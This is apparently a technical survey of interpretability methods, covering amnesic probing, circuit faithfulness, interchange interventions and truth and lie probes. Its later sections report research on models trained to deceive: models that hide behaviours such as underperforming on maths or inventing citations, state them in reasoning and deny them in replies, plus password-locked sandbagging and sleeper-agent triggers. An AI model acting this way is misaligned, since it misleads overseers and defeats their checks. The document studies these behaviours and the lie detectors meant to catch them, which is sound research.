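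The mistakes BERT made after part of speech was removed are good evidence that it uses part of speech, because they are the kind a model should make without that information. When the word was hidden, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal.

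Removal can also give different results from probing about where a model uses a property. With the word visible, probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where the model's accuracy fell by 41 points. This counts against the argument that BERT must process grammar in its early layers because probes for grammar do well there, although that argument concerned a larger version of BERT.

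### When removal damages other features

The direction a probe learns may differ from the one that represents the property in the model. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can happen even under ideal conditions, when the property has its own separate features and those features alone are enough to predict it perfectly.

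Their example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from activations that also encode gender. Suppose the two numbers in an activation stand for profession and gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. Removing the correct gender direction, $(0, 1)$, would turn both $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ into $(1, 0)$ and leave the predicted profession unchanged. But suppose the probe has learned $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing that direction turns $(1, 2)$ into $(-0.32, 0.24)$, as before, and $(1, -2)$ into $(1.6, -1.2)$. The two people differ only in gender, but the classifier now assigns them different professions.

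A probe trained to detect gender can also rely on profession because of how probes are trained. Kumar and colleagues consider probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest examples. If profession separates those few examples by gender, giving it some weight widens the margin, even though the probe was already 100% accurate without it.

To test this in practice, they trained classifiers to ignore a property by using data in which it never varied, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done. Removing the property should then have had no effect. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences and was trained to ignore whether a sentence contained a negation such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, repeated removal reduced this classifier to random guessing. Two classifiers for tweets fell below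 60% accuracy. In each case, someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the property.

Removing random directions doesn't guard against this error, because random directions are much less likely to line up with features the model needs. Giving the labels back to the model is a better check. With coarse part-of-speech labels, this fully restored BERT's accuracy, but Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model might have used the labels to make up for other damage. The objection doesn't apply to the result for phrase boundaries, because removing other useful features would have lowered accuracy, and accuracy didn't fall.

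The contradiction detector kept its accuracy when the property and the task were uncorrelated. Balancing the probe's training data is therefore a sensible precaution, but it isn't always possible. For example, part of speech will always be correlated with the next word, because very few words are determiners.

### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

In a recent experiment, by contrast, both the probe's readings and the model's output changed a lot, with little sign that one change caused the other. Ghosh (2026), in the LessWrong post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Linear probes for truth also shifted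 towards "true" on these statements.

Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, which is evidence against the explanation that the persona changes what the model represents as true and the model answers accordingly. If the persona had raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, for instance, a 13% reduction would bring it down only to about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing its direction reduced the persona's effect by only 1% to 18%.

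Ghosh concludes that the persona affects the answer through some other feature. He is fairly confident in the effect but less so in the mechanism, and the post covers only linear probes. The results show that the answers hardly depend on the directions Ghosh removed, but the answers could still depend on what the model represents about truth, because the same information could also exist in a form that linear probes miss or that later layers can restore.

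### When a redundant pathway hides the effect

Suppose two pathways carry the same property and either is enough for the right answer. Removing either one alone has no effect, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the model uses neither. A test has to remove both to show that the model needs the property.

Language models have redundancy of this kind, and some of it appears only after an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off units during training and would be an obvious explanation for such backups.

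In the amnesic experiments, Elazar and colleagues found a similar effect for information when they removed part of speech from single layers of BERT with the words visible. Removing it from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from a layer in the second half lowered it by 17 to 46 points. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so the early layers probably still held part of speech in another form, which later layers made linearly readable again.

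Interactions between layers also make ablations hard to interpret, even without backups. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer has just added. This happens on nearly every token in ordinary runs, and the strength of the correction depends on how much the earlier layer contributed. Ablating a layer therefore also weakens the next layer's correction, so the final change can be smaller than the size of the ablated contribution suggests. A probe placed straight after a layer may also decode something that the next layer partly erases.

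After a null result, researchers should train new probes on the later layers to see whether the property has come back. If it has, they can remove it from several layers at once, though this increases the risk of damaging other features.

### When the edit activates an unused pathway

Interventions can also make a direction look important when the model doesn't normally rely on it. Makelov and colleagues explain how with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

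$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The input affects the output only through the third.

The direction halfway between the first two is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations for inputs 5 and 1 differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of that difference along $v$ is $(2, 2, 0)$. Swapping the reading along $v$ from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 therefore changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third number, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed, but the new output makes it look as if $v$ carries the input. This happens because the disconnected first number differs between the two runs, and the edit transfers part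 of that difference to the dormant second number, which affects the output.

Each block of GPT-2 Small contains a sublayer called an MLP, which computes 3,072 numbers for each token and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as one about Mary and John going to a store that ended with "John gave a bottle of milk to". To answer "Mary", the model has to keep track of which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction that, when swapped, would make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched first inside an MLP and then in the main channel between layers. A score of 0% means the swap didn't change the model's preference for the right name, and a score above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

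| What was swapped | Inside the MLP | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the main channel, all three swaps had a similar effect. In the MLP, swapping the single direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole activation, which includes that direction, had none of the intended effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP plays no such role in normal runs. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the search can find an effective direction even where the model has learned nothing.

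Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too, because nothing prevents real inputs from producing activations along directions that have no effect. They demonstrate this by applying the test to the third hidden number in the toy network. After they remove its disconnected part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the only direction that carries the input.

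That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the swapping formula requires, gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction can affect the output of a single-output network. The toy network shows how the false positive arises, but it can't show that removing the disconnected part reliably detects one.

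Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the main channel, and they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several parts of the model contribute to this answer, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. In a separate experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may only force one particular answer.

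None of these objections explains why changing the MLP activation along the direction affected the answer when swapping the whole activation didn't. Makelov and colleagues concede that two real signals in the MLP might normally cancel out, but the MLP would then still have no net effect on the answer. Swapping the whole activation is therefore a useful check on any direction found by searching for an effect. It also helps to find the direction again without the search. For the main channel, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction most affects the attention components that pick out the name. Its cosine similarity with the direction from the search was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

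## Why matching outputs on most inputs does not identify the mechanism

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and an investigator proposes that it approves everyone who earns more than $40,000. The model does follow this rule, except that it rejects anyone who has been bankrupt. If 1% of applicants earn more than $40,000 and have been bankrupt, the proposed rule and the real one agree 99% of the time. The probability that 100 randomly chosen applicants include none of the exceptions is

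$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the wrong rule gets a perfect score in more than a third of such tests. More generally, if two rules differ on a fraction $p$ of inputs, $n$ random tests miss every difference with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one difference requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

It takes 299 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a difference between two mechanisms whose outputs differ on 1% of inputs, and about three million if they differ on one input in a million. The same problem affects any method that researchers judge by how well it predicts a model's decisions, as in the benchmark Pando.

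Someone who suspects that the model treats high-income applicants differently if they have a past bankruptcy needs to test only one such applicant. Choosing inputs on which two rules disagree takes far fewer tests than random sampling, but it works only for rules that someone has thought of.

Sampling fails completely if two features always occur together. If everyone in the bank's records who has been bankrupt also earns less than $40,000, the two rules agree on every record, and no test drawn from those records can separate them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which a method can't recover separately if every change in the data alters both. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. To tell the two rules apart, the bank's investigator would have to invent applicants who have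 been bankrupt and earn at least $40,000.

### Average and worst-case error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, distinguishes two ways to measure how far an explanation $g$ is from a model $f$:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[d(f(x), g(x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{err}_{\max} = \sup_{x}\, d(f(x), g(x))$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs and $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. If $d$ is 0 when the decisions match and 1 when they don't, the proposed loan rule has an average error of 0.01 and a worst-case error of 1. The average can never exceed the worst case, so any upper bound on the worst case also applies to the average, but the worst case can be high even when the average is low. Random tests estimate only the average. For a sleeper agent with a rare trigger, the explanation "this model is harmless" could have an average error close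 to zero.

Rao also proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. The proof measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a simpler explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model's function, so the model would be just as simple. The result nearly restates the definition, and it doesn't show where the errors are or how common they are. Even a huge network may compute a function that has a short program, in which case a short explanation can be exact.

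Even matching outputs on every input doesn't identify the mechanism. One program can check a list for duplicates by sorting it and comparing neighbouring items, and another by counting each item. Both give the same answer for every list, so we can only tell them apart with evidence about their intermediate steps.

### Scoring an explanation by the questions it answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a framework that covers questions about both outputs and intermediate steps. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer queries about the network. A researcher must specify:

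- the queries, with a probability distribution $\mu$ over them. A query can concern an ordinary run ("What does the network output here?") or an intervention ("What would it output if we set this unit to zero?")
- the class $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations, such as linear probes or circuits
- an error measure $D$, which compares the explanation's answer with the network's

The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the queries:

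$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. In the loan example, each query asks for the decision on one applicant, the allowed explanations are decision rules, and the proposed rule has a risk of 0.01. Probe accuracy fits the same formula, with queries about ordinary runs and classifiers as the allowed explanations. So does circuit faithfulness, with queries about the output when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

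The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the activations. Identifiability therefore depends on the queries and the allowed explanations as well as the network.

The framework separates four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Limited data or random variation makes the result unreliable | The wrong loan rule passes 100 random tests |
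| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation answers the queries badly | A straight line has to describe points on a circle |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations answer the queries equally well | Two features always occur together |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The score measures something other than what the claim is about | A paper reports decodability as evidence of use |

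More data can fix estimation error, but not non-identifiability. If the two loan rules differ on 1% of applicants, enough random tests will separate them, because only the true rule has a risk of zero. When the features always occur together, both rules have a risk of zero, however much data there is. Comparisons with null models, such as the Monte Carlo test, reveal much of the mismatch between measurements and claims, but they don't fix non-identifiability either.

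The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources. With probes and sparse autoencoders, many different predictors can fit the same data, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer predictors. With circuits, the network itself may have several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, and the remedy is to make more queries.

### Two pathways that are each sufficient

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the second source with a very small network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The possible circuits are $A$ alone, $B$ alone, both units, or neither. Running a circuit means setting every unit outside it to zero. Each circuit implies that intervening on the units outside it has no effect.

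| | Normal run, $X=0$ | Normal run, $X=1$ | $A$ set to 1, $X=0$ | $B$ set to 1, $X=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the circuits are perfectly faithful on normal runs. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no general preference for simplicity can break it, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. Choosing the smallest also rules out the circuit with both units, which is the only one that describes the whole network.

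Intervening on one unit at a time shows that both single-unit circuits are wrong. When $A$ is set to 1 and the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way.

If some explanation answers every query correctly, adding queries can only narrow the set of explanations that do. It was obvious which queries to add in this network. But in a large network with redundant pathways, some of which may operate only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

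### How many circuits fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

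When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuits didn't single out one explanation either.

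These counts probably overstate the problem for real models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has to match the network on only four cases, and two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers had only three units each, so the result is weak evidence about wide layers.

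Researchers can't search a language model this way, but they can test whether a published circuit has the properties they would expect. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six circuits. Two were synthetic, with a known mechanism compiled into the model. The other four came from earlier studies of transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, and each performs a different task:

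- completing a repeated sequence (induction)
- choosing the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function
- choosing the right person in sentences like the one about Mary and John
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year

The researchers applied three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the whole model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the performance of the model without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to that of the whole model. In the minimality test, removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to it.

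The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the Python circuit passed only minimality, and the other two passed none. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because it means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss one.

The four circuits were still far from arbitrary. Those for names and years, for example, were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the one for names, with little loss of faithfulness. So we can't use faithfulness scores to tell the published circuit for years from one half its size. The removed connections may have been useless, or they may have included a redundant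 pathway, like the one missing from the circuit with only $A$.

### When the more faithful circuit matches the model less often

Faithfulness can also put circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, scored the faithfulness of a circuit $S$ by comparing its output probabilities $p_S$ with the whole model's $p_M$:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x) \parallel p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

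A score of zero means a perfect match. They then ran each circuit on new prompts and measured $Q(S)$, the share on which it gave the same answer as the model. For the task about years, they instead measured how often the circuit chose a later year. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had lower $Q$.

The researchers found the circuits by running four automatic search methods thirty times each on four language-model tasks. They compared only circuits of equal size found by the same method. When they replaced the signals outside a circuit with activations from other prompts, between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs were misranked, depending on the method.

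These mistakes usually made little difference to $Q$. In misranked pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness had a $Q$ 0.9 to 2 percentage points lower on average. With only 100 test prompts, one point is about one prompt, so chance probably explains some of the reversals. The two measures can also disagree for a harmless reason, since $F$ depends on all the output probabilities and $Q$ only on the final answer.

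Replacing the outside signals with zeros made the rankings worse. Among edited versions of the published circuit for years, 53.4% of pairs were misranked, with an average loss of about 26 points, so choosing by faithfulness was worse than choosing at random. Part of this gap comes from the change in conditions, because $Q$ still used activations from other prompts instead of zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to the unusual inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it is replaced. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the signals from outside the circuit to their values in the intact model and recalculated faithfulness. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from was enough.

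The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher. But the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and a restored signal can give a circuit information it wouldn't have computed itself. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily any ranking can be reversed.

The study's metric, $Q$, also measures output agreement under intervention. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the actual mechanism, so a higher $Q$ doesn't mean a circuit is the right one. They also tested ten small models built to contain a known circuit. In nine, the circuits found by one search method agreed with the model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. In one model, the averages were 100% and 97.8%.

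### Swapping intermediate values

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests an explanation's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Suppose a network receives four items and has to say whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. A proposed algorithm first checks whether the first pair is equal, then checks the second pair, and finally compares the results. To test the first step:

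1. Run the algorithm on a base input, such as (3, 3, 5, 8). The first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is no.
2. Take the result of the first step from a source input, such as (2, 7, 4, 4), where the first pair is unequal. With this result swapped in, both pairs count as unequal, and the algorithm's answer changes to yes.
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace the part of its activation that supposedly stores the result of the first step with the corresponding part from the source run.
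4. Check whether the network also answers yes.

IIA is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. In the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, IIA is one minus the risk when the queries are swaps.

The result of a step may be spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert back:

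$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the chosen coordinates taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

Researchers usually train $\phi$ to make IIA as high as possible and then measure IIA on new swaps. In most studies $\phi$ is linear, but the definition does not require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, some map gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm and any network, provided that:

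- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm can be fitted to the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input, as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes. After a swap, the coordinates can be enough to identify both the base and the source. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table. It finds the answer the algorithm would give and returns an activation that makes the network give the same answer.

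In practice, the maps could fit even networks that didn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task that requires choosing the right name. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% on models with random weights. Such maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. If the network can't do the task, the map must be supplying much of the computation, just as a flexible probe can.

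The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and two results suggest that finding a useful one is harder. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. In the task with two pairs, one proposed algorithm copied the first item and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near chance (50%) even with the nonlinear map. They think the map was too small for this algorithm.

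### Restricting the explanations or asking more

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose during training along with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end, which looks much more like a measurement of the network. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but can't justify it formally. IIA with a linear map was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task. As with a restricted probe, a low score may mean only that the map was too simple.

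Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the small XOR network by matching each algorithm's steps to groups of units, without a flexible map. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

Richer queries can help distinguish mechanisms when outputs can't. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count the numbers to detect duplicates. They then generated 100 networks for each algorithm. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy is almost no help in identifying which algorithm a network uses.

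Sun and Toneva compare two networks by generating variants of each that keep its algorithm, then checking whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and 1 if neither the variants nor the other network is consistently closer, as expected if the two networks share an algorithm. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

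This method shows whether two networks work alike, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they use. It also needs variants that preserve the algorithm. For real language models, Sun and Toneva made these variants by altering components outside a published circuit, so the comparison depends on how accurately that circuit was identified.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all candidate explanations when no available query can distinguish them. If a researcher has observed only normal runs of the network with two pathways, the correct report is that either pathway is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that evidence identifies only a set of explanations. A list of 910,000 interpretations would not be useful, but a researcher could report what they have in common, such as a unit that appears in every valid circuit.

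Others doubt that uniqueness matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to require only that an explanation support prediction and control. Finding a unique mechanism seems to add little for someone who only needs to predict a model's decisions on familiar inputs.

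Control is more demanding because it involves changing the network, and explanations that give the same predictions for every normal run can give different predictions about the effects of a change. Someone who accepts the circuit with only $A$ would expect disabling $A$ to stop the behaviour, but $B$ would keep it going.

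## Probing for truth, belief and lying when the labels are uncertain

The bank's investigator could check a proposed rule against the model's recorded decisions, but nobody has a similar record of what a language model believes. Researchers who probe for belief usually collect true and false statements, run them through the model and train a probe on the activations. They label the statements using their own knowledge of the world, but their claim is about what the model believes.

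Several properties fit such labels equally well. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, most people would say so, and so would almost any speaker a model might imitate. None of this holds for "Paris is the capital of Japan". A probe trained on statements like these could be detecting truth, common opinion or what the current speaker would say, and its accuracy would be the same. The three properties give different labels for statements like "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which is false but widely repeated. They also give different labels when a model plays a character, like the scholar from 1500 in Ghosh's experiment.

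Models can also be mistaken, and a probe that correctly identifies a model's false belief is scored as wrong, as in Harding's example of "waltzes". If a model has false beliefs about 20% of the test statements, a perfect belief probe would be 80% accurate against labels that record whether each statement is true.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center set out this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond, and an AI that predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's activations might then carry the information that the diamond is gone, even though the video it predicts looks normal.

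Someone could try to extract this information by training a "reporter", a second network that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The training data would have to come from cases that people can judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well on them:

- a direct translator, which answers according to what the AI knows about the diamond
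- a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer

The two reporters disagree only when people would be mistaken, and in those cases the training labels would be wrong too. So the task is not identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't help. Preferring the simpler reporter may not help either, because if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could take more computation than imitating a person.

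The report deliberately looks for the worst case, and a linear probe is much too small to simulate a person. But a language model learns to predict human writing, so its activations may already encode what people would say, and then the probe wouldn't need to simulate anyone.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

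1. Turn each question $q_i$ into two texts, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No".
2. Record an activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.
3. Train a probe $p$, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimise

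$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big]$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second pushes one of them towards zero, because otherwise a probe could make the first term zero by always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$. A perfect probe and its exact opposite both have zero loss, so researchers still have to decide whether a high probability means "true" or "false".

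The method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten datasets. It also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the model to answer wrongly, which suggested that it was finding something other than the model's likely output.

But nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set

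$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero even if the feature is whether the question contains the word "banana".

A linear probe can't represent every such feature, so the proof doesn't show what the method will find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by randomly adding either "banana" or "shed" to film reviews, and the probes tended to sort the reviews by the added word instead of by sentiment. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to predict her opinion. The method appears to find whichever feature stands out most among those that fit, which may not be truth.

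Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both kinds of truth probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on labelled statements and tested them on negated versions, such as "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun". A probe for truth should have stayed accurate, but accuracy fell sharply, often to about the level of guessing. Probes from contrast-consistent search could reach a low loss and still be inaccurate, so a low loss was poor evidence that the search had worked. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded only that these methods hadn't found beliefs in language models, not that the models have none.

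Later lie detectors have had similar problems. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, which reviews a lie-detection contest, reports that each of five linear probes significantly reversed its ranking on at least one new dataset. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes often failed when models played characters who reject facts. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model). If the wording matters that much, researchers can't assume that a probe has found a single direction for lying.

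### Whether the test models were lying

Most of this research defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. To test a lie detector, researchers need models that make statements they believe are false, and they often train models to do this. But a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to give that answer automatically.

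*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of open models that earlier studies had trained to deceive, and for most families found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some developers had checked only that the deceptive behaviour appeared. One team had trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

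The strongest evidence came from models trained to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it, but one trained to assume a female user assumed a male one in 23% of new tests. Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers most often started from, also gave unreliable answers about itself. According to the LessWrong summary of *Did you lie?*, before anyone had trained it to have things like hidden goals, it falsely confessed to them on 17% to 27% of questions.

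Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The models had seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing citations, assuming that the user is female, or underperforming on maths questions in English. To create each model, the researchers had Qwen answer about 2,000 questions under secret instructions, then removed the instructions and trained Qwen on lightly edited answers. The models state the hidden behaviour in the reasoning text they write before replying, but deny it in the reply.

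The researchers verified the beliefs in two ways. They discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But training had included reasoning text, so the model might have learned to produce this text by reflex too. They therefore also set new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery" reveals the speaker's gender, and a model that believes its user is female should write "allée" instead of "allé".

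The gender models based on the older version of Qwen used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are good evidence that the training generalised beyond the original questions. The other four behaviours had no such test, so the evidence for those beliefs comes from the reasoning text.

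### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- an Apollo probe, which averages a linear probe's scores over the model's reply and follows an earlier design from the company Apollo Research
- a Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you lie in the last message?"
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions asked after the statement
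- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply and rates its confidence that the model is lying

In the first test, the researchers told 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie. They used only questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. On the 13 models trained to lie, the detectors that didn't read the reasoning did much worse. The table gives medians, and the figures for prompted lies come from the corresponding versions of Qwen.

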